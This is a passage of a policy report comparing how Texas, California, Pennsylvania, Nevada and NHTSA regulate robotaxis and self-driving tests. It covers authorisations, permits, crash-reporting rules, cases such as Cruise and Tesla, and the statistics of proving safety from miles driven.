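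The Texas law improves on Arizona's in one respect. Arizona's test is whether a vehicle is in safe "mechanical" condition, which may not cover bad software. The Texas law refers to "operational" condition, which almost certainly does, and it mentions adjusting the driving system as a way to correct a fault. However, the power applies only to vehicles operating under an authorisation, so it could not stop tests like Uber's.

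The law also doesn't clearly cover software faults shared across a fleet. It refers to a vehicle in unsafe condition and to suspending the authorisation "for the vehicle", but cars in a robotaxi fleet mostly run the same software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all. TxDMV describes suspending the authorisation as a whole, but a company with one faulty car and several hundred others on the road would have every reason to dispute that reading.

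### The incidents around the new rules

*Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), from EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, connects the rules to robotaxis that blocked first responders. Such incidents cannot be the whole explanation, because the legislature had finished with the bill by June 2025 and the best-known ones came later. They do explain why people were paying attention when enforcement began.

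Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin the month the bill became law. The service started with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025), and within days federal officials were asking about traffic violations. Tesla removed the observers in January 2026. The 2017 law did not require Tesla to tell the state about the launch or the removal of the observers, though the removal was at least as important for safety as Uber's switch from two operators to one.

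Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more trouble because it had many more cars. Some of them illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, and Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 while its cars stayed on the road. In a recall, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the federal regulator, NHTSA, and fixes it, which for a robotaxi usually means changing the software. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026), a Waymo car briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting on Austin's Sixth Street in early 2026. In April another drove into flood water in San Antonio. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles over that incident and, according to the automated news summary site Particle News, paused service in some Texas cities because of flooded roads.

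Of these incidents, the new stop power would most likely have covered the flood, since a passenger in a car that drives into deep water can drown. The ambulance is a harder case, because the department would have to show that a short delay was likely to kill someone or harm their health.

School buses are the hardest case. A single illegal pass is very unlikely to hit a child. Suppose that one in a thousand does. Twenty passes then carry a 2% chance of hitting a child, and about 700 carry a 50% chance. If "likely" means more likely than not, the department would have to watch hundreds of passes before it could act. If it means likely to happen eventually, given enough driving, a handful would be enough. The statute does not settle this, and the department's advice that it is "unlikely" to act below the threshold suggests that it will be cautious. A test that counted repeated traffic offences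 would suit software better, because software tends to repeat a mistake until somebody changes it.

In practice, federal law and the companies' own decisions mostly determined how the vehicles operated, even after the state's rules came into force. In July 2026 NHTSA told robotaxi companies to stop getting in the way of first responders and gave them until the end of the month to make changes, according to KLVI AM 560's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

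### Austin's log and Houston's lack of one

Austin publishes an online dashboard showing how often robotaxi incidents occur there. Houston told ABC13 that it has no equivalent (*New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026), although Waymo also operates there and one of its cars tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way in March 2026. State law was the same for both cities. Austin chose to collect reports, although it had no power to make the companies contribute.

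The city's voluntary log probably misses many minor collisions, and it doesn't include the miles driven, so it can't be used to calculate a collision rate. On 4 June the dashboard showed a single collision in 2026. Yet FOX 26 Houston had mentioned dozens of complaints in Austin about vehicles stalling, speeding and crashing. According to Parameter, a trade site, federal records list 17 incidents involving Tesla's Austin cars alone between July 2025 and April 2026. Two of those caused minor injuries and one put somebody in hospital. Tesla redacted the accounts of what happened. These counts cover different periods and use different definitions, so they do not directly contradict each other.

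Even so, the log is useful because it let officials in Austin see stalled cars and blocked streets accumulate and report the pattern to a company or a federal regulator. Houston has no log, so a year with few incidents looks the same there as a year with many.

The public can now also report serious safety concerns through TxDMV's website, according to the department's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Corrie Thompson, the department's enforcement director, told the June meeting that staff were evaluating the complaints received so far and would ask the companies for information. Details of open cases stay private, but a closed case appears on a company's public record if it ends in a sanction. Annual reports also break down closed complaints by outcome.

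Katie Carmichael of the self-driving truck company Waabi, an industry member of the committee, worried about publishing a total that included complaints the department could not act on. Her concern about raw totals is fair, but the department could easily publish the number of complaints that staff dismissed alongside the total. The public would then learn about a problem before a sanction rather than after.

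None of this produces a crash rate, because the law requires companies to report collisions under the same rules as human drivers but does not specifically require them to report miles, near misses or software changes. When a Senate committee met in August 2026 to study the vehicles, its agenda included their effect on traffic collisions, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate* (2026). To calculate a crash rate, the senators would have had to get the miles from the companies.

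### The first six months

By 29 June, 16 companies held authorisations covering 1,457 vehicles. Parameter's figures for late May put Waymo first with 577, followed by Avride with 317, Nuro with 47, Tesla with 42 and Amazon's Zoox with 35. These are the first official fleet sizes Texas has had, a gain from the new law. But TxDMV does not publish a complete list of holders, so the public has to search by name or number. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*, a private tracker of the state's records, listed Waymo with 736 vehicles and no closed complaints on 1 September. Given what the department publishes, Waymo could have had no complaints at all or many open ones. Apparently no company has had its authorisation suspended or revoked.

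In September, Tesla launched its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, in Austin. Passengers have no way to control it in an emergency, as the Associated Press notes in *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Senate Bill 2807 had already dropped the rule that ride-hailing cars need four doors, which would have excluded the two-door Cybercab. Because the authorisation belongs to the company, which adds and removes vehicles itself, the state had no decision to make about the new design as long as Tesla kept its statements and emergency plan up to date. Austin's emergency crews did train on the car, according to Leh's *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (2026), published four weeks after the launch.

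The industry likes the arrangement. AVIA, the trade association for autonomous vehicle companies, called Texas a national leader with a "proactive regulatory framework" in an October 2025 presentation to Virginia's legislators (*Joint House-Senate Transportation Committee Meeting*, 2025). The companies also have a large say in what comes next. Of the 20 advisory committee members who introduced themselves in June, 11 worked for businesses that develop self-driving vehicles, and the committee elected one of them, from the trucking firm Kodiak AI, to preside. The other members included police officers from Austin and its school district, who know the ambulance and school-bus problems first-hand.

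The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, is more cautious than the trade association. In a comment to the Senate committee, *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), it argued that three months was too short to judge the programme and that the findings of complaint reviews would be crucial later. Both points seem right, but TxDMV is likely to act only on complaints about serious injury. These are rare even in a fleet that drives badly, so the state could wait years for enough of them to compare companies. Near misses and traffic offences would allow a comparison much sooner.

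Critics object mainly to the self-certification. Quartz's question about Tesla's Level 4 claim is the strongest form of this objection, because companies with doubtful records fill in the same form and get the same authorisation as those with good ones. Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll* that a June 2026 poll found Texans in favour of self-driving vehicles but wanting stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

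The biggest restriction on Waymo's service in the months after enforcement began came from outside Texas. In November 2026, two traffic incidents led California's regulators to step in, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every market it serves, according to *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026).

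## California and other permit states: what approval produced

In California, a company must apply to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and wait for a decision before it tests a self-driving car on a public road, even with a safety driver at the wheel. Texas and Arizona lack this leverage over companies. Pennsylvania and Nevada have also reviewed applications, and the federal government reviews requests to run cars without standard controls.

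### Three permits and two agencies

California adopted rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and added rules for driverless operation in 2018. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody in the car, and deployment, meaning ordinary public service. Testers must train their drivers, try the system under controlled conditions first and report crashes, and they may not charge fares. They must also prove that they can pay $5 million in damages, so the delivery start-up with $2 million in assets would have to buy insurance or stay off the road.

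As of January 2019, the DMV had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver and only one for testing without, according to the NTSB. By June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver and six had received permits to test without one, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Three had received permits to deploy cars with no driver.

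A robotaxi company has to satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, as well as the DMV. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the two agencies' jurisdictions as overlapping, and they have not always agreed. San Francisco asked the commission to set safety requirements before it allowed robotaxis to expand. In August 2023 the commission nevertheless let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, offer paid rides round the clock. Within days Cruise cars froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

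Before testing driverless cars, a company must send local authorities written notice of the roads, the dates and hours, and the number of cars, but the authorities cannot refuse the testing. California's approval regime therefore includes a notification regime for cities such as San Francisco.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

From 2014, companies with testing permits had to report each year how many miles their cars had driven themselves and how many times the system or the safety driver had switched automated driving off. Dividing the first number by the second gives miles per disengagement, which looks like a safety score.

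Suppose two firms, Cautious and Bold, each run identical software for 100,000 miles and encounter the same 110 difficult situations. In 100 of these, the software would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing if it kept driving. In the other ten, the chance would be 1 in 20. Cautious hands control to the safety driver whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, while Bold does so only when it exceeds 1 in 100. Assume that a safety driver who takes over always prevents the crash.

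| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 110 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | About 900 | 10,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0 | 0.1 |

Bold scores eleven times better, yet it is the only one of the two that would be expected to hit anything. The NTSB raised this problem in its report on the Tempe crash, citing work by Koopman and Osyk. A company could improve its score simply by raising the threshold at which its system disengages.

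The counts still have some use within a single company. If its threshold stays fixed, a falling count probably means that its software is improving. But in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the California DMV described the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

The reports also left out most of the driving, because a company with a deployment permit did not have to file them. It did not have to send crash reports to the DMV either, although companies did so voluntarily and had to file them with the federal government. Permit holders drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly.

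### What California measures now

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV finished rewriting its rules and abolished disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", a conclusion the state took twelve years to reach. Manufacturers had also lobbied against the reports, though in this case they had a good argument.

Companies now report crashes and miles driven under every kind of permit, along with three types of event. The first is hard braking, in which a test car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer. The state sets these thresholds, so companies cannot choose their own. Hard braking matters because rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study the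 California Assembly cites, and most of Uber's incidents before the Tempe crash were also rear-end collisions. But companies must report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes most residential streets.

Companies must also report when a driverless car stops in a live lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it. Until 2026, the DMV learned of such stoppages from the news and social media. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

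The third event, a system failure, is the closest to the old measure and shares part of its weakness. A company reports one when its test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. If a driver takes over because the software has misjudged a pedestrian, the company may decide that nothing malfunctioned. Uber's software in Tempe was, in a sense, working as Uber had designed it. The definition includes degraded performance, which should catch some of these cases, but the company is the first to decide whether an event qualifies.

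The rewritten rules also require applicants to describe their safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. DMV staff now examine its substance, may consult outside experts, and must refuse an application that remains deficient. Most cars must cover 50,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 miles without one before deployment. A company must apply again to extend driverless tests to a new area, to different hours, or to speeds more than 15 mph higher.

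That list does not include new software versions. The DMV's draft would have required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change, but the DMV deleted this requirement after commenters called it unclear and burdensome. Unless officials request an update, a two-year permit can therefore rest on a safety case for software that the cars no longer run. The DMV also dropped a proposed signal on the outside of the car to show emergency crews that it was driving itself. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected to that deletion.

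### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing and fled. She fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car then began to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Bryant Walker Smith wanted a car that fails in a live lane to pull over, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was.

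Cruise briefed the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed them video from the car's cameras that ended at the first stop and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. A Cruise spokesperson disputed this account, saying the company had shared the material proactively and swiftly, according to the newsletter article *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*.

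On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect, but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in force (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The grounds included that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The misrepresentation ground may be the most useful provision in the California rules, because in Arizona and Texas a suspension on safety grounds depends on the condition of the vehicles, regardless of what the company has concealed about them.

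The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, whereas Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing after eight. Arizona's decision was somewhat easier, because Uber had already stopped its own tests and nobody disputed that its car had killed someone. The DMV did not have the full video for the first eleven days, a delay the law did not cause. The other eleven days are harder to explain, because officials had by then seen the car drag a woman along the street, and the rules already allowed them to suspend the permits immediately.

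Once the DMV acted, the procedure favoured caution. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, and a request would not have lifted the suspension in the meantime. In Texas, a company can keep driving for up to 34 days while it contests a notice. Cruise's suspension also had no end date, and the company could not resume until it satisfied the DMV that it had fixed the problem.

Cruise halted its robotaxis across the United States. In 2024 it paid $112,500 in a settlement with the utilities commission and agreed to a $1.5 million penalty with NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The total, about $2.1 million, was trivial for General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage, because a robotaxi company has little business if it cannot remove the driver.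 Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver. General Motors ended its funding in late 2024, partly for other reasons, including the expense of the business, and the robotaxi service did not return.

The 2026 rules let the DMV formally impose the kind of restrictions it obtained by persuasion in August 2023. It can cut a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a human in the car again. Suspensions normally need 15 days' notice, but officials must act immediately if they find an "imminent hazard".

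California's DMV still depends on companies to hand over evidence against themselves, an arrangement that failed in October 2023, when the DMV did not receive all the footage. Since January 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to a company whose car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules specify no penalty for the violation.

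### Pennsylvania's voluntary permits

Before the Tempe crash, Uber tested in Pittsburgh without state guidance. Pennsylvania's transport department published its guidance in July 2018, and the officials who wrote it told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced them. Companies could apply for a testing permit, but the law did not require one.

An applicant described its vehicles and drivers and acknowledged that it met 12 criteria, covering areas such as data recording and operator training. It also submitted either a plan for reducing risks or the voluntary safety self-assessment that NHTSA encourages developers to write. The plan had to address tired and inattentive operators, a risk Uber had neglected in Tempe. A company testing above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a lone operator.

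All six companies testing in the state applied for permits. The department asked each of them for more documents or clarification, so none received a permit based on its first submission alone. When the NTSB reported in late 2019, all six had two people in each car.

The federal self-assessment was also voluntary, but only 16 developers had submitted one by then, while California alone had approved 62 for testing. Pennsylvania's officials thought companies applied because a permit worked as a stamp of approval. That is plausible, and the federal scheme offered no such endorsement because NHTSA did not evaluate the submissions. It also matters that only six companies applied, all soon after a death, and that Uber could hardly have returned to Pittsburgh's streets without the state's approval.

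The NTSB thought that other states might need to make applications mandatory. A voluntary scheme depends on the least careful companies seeking approval, even though they have the most to lose from being questioned. Still, the six requests for more information suggest that reviewing applications is worthwhile. Companies with good reason to impress the department submitted incomplete paperwork, which would have been accepted under self-certification.

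### Two approvals from 2026

On 20 August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved robotaxi services by Tesla, Waymo and Aviari in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. For the first 12 months Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each. Before carrying passengers, the companies had to supply vehicle inspection documents, proof of insurance and their fares, and give first responders a 24-hour contact. The authority would issue permits only after its staff had verified that the companies met the conditions. Any change to the operating area or conditions needs prior approval, as in California.

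A fleet cap limits the size of an operation, which negligence law seldom does. However, Nevada's caps are so high that they may not restrain anyone in the first year. Tesla's cap is more than three times the number of vehicles authorised in Texas for all companies combined that June. The caps also do not reflect experience. Waymo had far more authorised vehicles in Texas than Tesla did, yet Nevada gave Tesla a limit five times as high as Waymo's. If the caps were meant to keep unproven systems small, Tesla's would presumably be the lower one. The commissioners may have set the figures to match the companies' plans, in which case the caps are more a record of those plans than a safety measure.

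Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, needed a federal waiver for its vehicle's design because federal standards assume a human driver. The vehicle has no steering wheel, and its four seats face inwards. Zoox first received an exemption for demonstrations in August 2025 and gave free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted a two-year exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year in commercial service, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Zoox can charge for rides once it also has state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

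NHTSA had the power to refuse, but critics doubt that it had enough evidence to decide. Peter Kurdock, a lawyer for the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained that there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's application. The objection is serious, because a year of free public rides should have produced some data. Reason worried about favouritism. NHTSA intends its oversight to "evolve as Zoox's technology advances", and a regulator that learns the subject from one company may end up writing rules that suit it. Biber and Ruhl's point about permits also applies, since Zoox has paid the fixed costs of a process its rivals have yet to start.

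### What reviewers changed and what they missed

The changes officials are known to have made before cars went on the road were usually visible in the paperwork. Pennsylvania got fuller plans for managing operators, and its speed threshold gave companies a reason to keep two people in the car. Nevada got inspection records and emergency contacts. These changes are worthwhile, and a second person in the car might well have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

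Review was much worse at catching rare software faults. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai, which had a California permit, hit a central divider and a traffic sign. One of the car's diagnostic functions could flag a harmless rounding difference as a location error. When this happened, the system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. No official would have found the fault in an application, and Pony.ai's engineers had not found it either. The DMV quickly took away the permit, and by late 2022 had restored it on condition that somebody sat in the driver's seat.

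It is more debatable whether the permit process missed something in Cruise's case. An expert reviewer could have asked how a car that had been in a collision would check what was beneath it before moving again. But under the 2018 rules, a company seeking a deployment permit certified that its cars could obey the rules of the road, and a car can obey all of them and still drag a person. A safety case would at least give a reviewer something to question. The requirement is only months old, so nobody can yet say whether it works.

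### The cost in delay

For ordinary cars, California's permits have not obviously driven testing away. Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles there in a year, and Waymo carried 1.37 million passengers in the state in September 2025. Some of this activity is there because many of the engineers live nearby, so it does not show that permits impose no burden. The fee is $3,600 for up to ten vehicles. The mileage rules are a greater burden, though ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile stage in 50 days. The DMV must check within ten business days that an application is complete, but the review that follows has no deadline, so a company cannot plan around a decision date.

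The mileage stages are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Google's record, 50,000 miles without a crash is still compatible with a rate of about one crash every 17,000 miles. The stages are better understood as a period for finding obvious faults while a safety driver is present.

California banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026, and the rule change that lifted the ban took 20 months from first draft to final rule. Companies based in California took their heavy trucks to states such as Texas, the trade site Carrier Atlas reports. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), Aurora, a Silicon Valley developer, had been testing in Texas since the year before. The ban caused this delay, and a working permit system for trucks would have avoided much of it.

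California's ban on testing heavy autonomous trucks moved the risk more than it reduced it, because Texans shared their roads with the trucks while California's officials learned nothing from the tests. The new rules partly fix this. A trucking company must log 500,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can test a truck in California with no one in the cab, and up to 400,000 of those miles can be driven elsewhere if the company submits the reports California requires. The DMV may therefore receive records of Texas tests that Texas never required.

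## The federal crash-reporting order and the safety data it produced

Before 2021, NHTSA learned about self-driving tests largely from what companies chose to tell it. It encouraged developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment covering 12 subjects, such as cyber security, data recording and what the car does when its system fails, and offered a template. Only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019, and NHTSA evaluated none of the assessments.

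After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to make the assessments mandatory and check them for proper safeguards, including ways to monitor the person behind the wheel. NHTSA (2020) declined three months later. Its acting administrator, James Owens, wrote that he knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information, and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety.

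The point about consensus is partly right, because an official can't grade a safety document without a standard. But an official doesn't need an agreed metric to find out whether a company checks that its operators are watching the road, which was the key question in Tempe.

In June 2021, fifteen months after Owens's letter, NHTSA imposed a compulsory duty through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes but not to submit a plan before they test. The first version went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*.

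NHTSA could already order any person to file reports, so it did not need a new law. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that its older early-warning rules were a poor fit for the new technology. Under those rules, manufacturers reported deaths and injuries only quarterly, and only when someone had claimed that a defect was to blame. The reports did not show whether the vehicle had an automated system, and companies that operated such vehicles without making them did not have to report.

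### Which crashes a company must report

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names and serves with it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. A start-up does not have to report crashes until NHTSA adds it to the list. Texas also requires no filings from companies that test with safety drivers, so a new company could run prototypes with safety drivers on public roads there without having to tell a state or federal regulator about a crash.

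The order covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 systems, which a human must supervise. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a company could attribute a crash to the human driver whenever its software had handed back control a second earlier. Reporting deadlines depend on the type of system and the harm.

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
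|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
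| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from the time the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper, and the company must report even if it has not confirmed the facts. Early reports may therefore contain mistakes, but NHTSA hears about the crash while the evidence is fresh. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

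### What the amendments changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The 2023 version mostly wrote down existing practice and made some changes the industry had asked for, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, went further by extending the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. NHTSA explained that its staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that companies usually contacted it directly about notable crashes. This is a sensible reason to drop a deadline that kept company staff on call every weekend.

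NHTSA lost more information through two other changes. Until 2025, a company with nothing to report had to say so every month. Now it files nothing, so NHTSA cannot tell from its files whether a company had no crashes or failed to report them. The $1,000 threshold also excludes minor collisions in which another vehicle hits the automated one. Collisions of that type made up most of Uber's recorded incidents before Tempe, and a series of them can be a sign that the automated vehicle brakes unexpectedly. NHTSA accepts that an automated car can contribute to a crash while stationary, but after reviewing thousands of reports, it concluded that minor collisions were less likely to give it anything to act on.

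For Level 2 systems, companies no longer report crashes whose only listed consequence is a tow. The campaign group Consumer Reports objected to this in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, arguing that NHTSA should be strengthening the programme.

The order is a light burden compared with a permit system. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours and that the industry will spend 19,208 hours a year on the order, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The labour costs about $2.4 million, spread over some 110 companies. Thierer's objection that paperwork favours the powerful is much weaker against a duty this small, especially since the burden grows with the number of crashes.

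The current order runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. Sidley notes speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order, but NHTSA kept it unchanged in *Agency Information Collection Activities*, published in May 2026, after public comments that mostly supported an extension. NHTSA also plans to write the order into permanent regulations. It originally aimed to publish a proposal in November 2025, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but had not done so by May 2026. The federal rulemaking agenda, kept by the White House budget office (OMB), lists a separate plan to seek comment on how to assess the safety of automated driving systems, a question on which Owens found no consensus in 2020.

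### Crash counts without miles

NHTSA expects 67 companies to report about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems, and 43 companies to report about 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. It publishes charts and data files with the reports for each company. But companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the files alone. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with more crashes than another may have driven many more miles.

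The same problem makes raw crash totals unsuitable for comparing permissive states with permit states. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven about 150 million miles without a driver in California, 92 million in Arizona and 21 million in Texas. If they crashed equally often per mile everywhere, California would record about seven times as many Waymo crashes as Texas, even though California has the strictest rules of the three.

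Several commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage. It refused, saying that the order is meant to give early warning, not to rate safety performance, and that investigators can request the miles when they need them. This is reasonable for finding defects. If ten cars running the same software hit the same kind of gate, the software probably has a fault, however far the fleet has driven. But the public cannot calculate a company's crash rate unless the company publishes its mileage.

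*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles, using California's reports of 23.4 million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024. However, the incidents came from several jurisdictions, while the miles came only from California, and the incidents included near misses and software anomalies. The paper includes a caution about comparing this figure with crash rates for human drivers. The number of incidents rose slightly over time and the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was distinguishable from chance.

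### Crashes the files miss

A company can report only the crashes it learns about. Suppose that maker A receives detailed data from its cars and learns of 90% of their crashes, while maker B receives little data and learns of 30%. If A's cars have 100 crashes and B's have 200, the federal files will list 90 for A and 60 for B, so B will look safer despite having twice as many crashes.

This problem mainly affects Level 2 systems, because private owners drive the cars and may never contact the manufacturer. Consumer Reports (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of the second, in Philadelphia, from NTSB investigators a month after it happened. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data.

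Consumer Reports wants manufacturers that are technically able to monitor their vehicles to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. That doesn't answer the complaint, because the definition covers only information a company has received and gives it no reason to look for more. A manufacturer can report fewer crashes by collecting less data.

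Companies that operate driverless fleets miss fewer crashes because they run the cars themselves and the cars carry many sensors. The weakness in their data is that a company may not honestly report what it detects, as Cruise's incomplete crash reports showed.

Other errors can make a total too high. Before June 2025, a car's manufacturer, its software developer and its operator might each report the same crash. NHTSA now generally wants one report per crash and labels reports that appear to describe the same one, but the labels are unreliable if a company leaves out or mistypes the vehicle's identification number. Some companies also recorded Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse.

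Finally, an event counts as a crash only if a vehicle hits something or someone. This excludes much of the conduct, such as blocking ambulances, that led NHTSA to warn robotaxi companies in July 2026 (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). Companies must report a robotaxi that scrapes a bollard but not one that delays an ambulance for ten minutes without touching it. NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden.

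### Tesla's redactions

The order lets companies claim three parts of a report as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative of what happened. To hide any of the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA a justification. NHTSA keeps those words confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Until then, the company decides what the public can read, which is rather like self-certification.

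Tesla redacted the narrative field in its reports on robotaxi crashes in Austin. The reports still include details such as the month, the type of road and the severity of the injuries, but not why the car crashed. Crashes with the same entries in these other fields can have very different causes. If a car is hit from behind after stopping for a red light, the other driver is probably to blame, but if it stopped for a shadow, the software probably is.

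A narrative can also show who was driving. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla filed four more reports in mid-2026, one for a collision classed as involving a remote operator. A remote operator's mistake calls for a different remedy from a software error.

Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. A developer has a legitimate interest in hiding how its software makes decisions, but removing an entire crash narrative seems inconsistent with NHTSA's instruction that companies keep their confidentiality claims narrow. NHTSA says that federal law forbids it to release information that a company has properly claimed as confidential, but that it will keep reviewing the claims.

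State governments also cannot see the withheld text. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles must show that a car endangers the public before it can suspend the car's authorisation, but NHTSA cannot show it the text Tesla bracketed. The department would have to get an account of the crash from Tesla or the police. The transport departments of Texas and Virginia were among the bodies that raised concerns about the published data in spring 2026.

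### From reports to recalls

The order has led to investigations. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust while the company's Level 2 system was on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had hit gates and chains, following an investigation that drew partly on such reports. NHTSA says that Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations, but it did not name them or count the resulting recalls in its 2026 request to extend the order. This makes it difficult to judge how many defects NHTSA would have missed without the order.

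NHTSA would have found some of these problems without the order, because it also uses consumer complaints and news reports. The order would not have covered Waymo's illegal passes of stopped school buses, because the cars hit nothing. It is most useful for crashes that are too minor to make the news and become worrying only when several look alike.

### How many miles count as evidence

Even with perfect reporting and known mileage, deaths are too rare to settle whether most companies' cars are safe. Suppose that a fleet causes deaths at a true rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

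e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

This is the source of the rule of thumb applied earlier to Google's 700,000 miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3/n falls to that rate when n is about 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The 42 vehicles that Tesla had authorised in Texas in late May 2026 would need about 180 years if each drove 100 miles a day. With a human death rate of one per 80 million miles, which is closer to the recent American average, the required distance falls to about 240 million miles.

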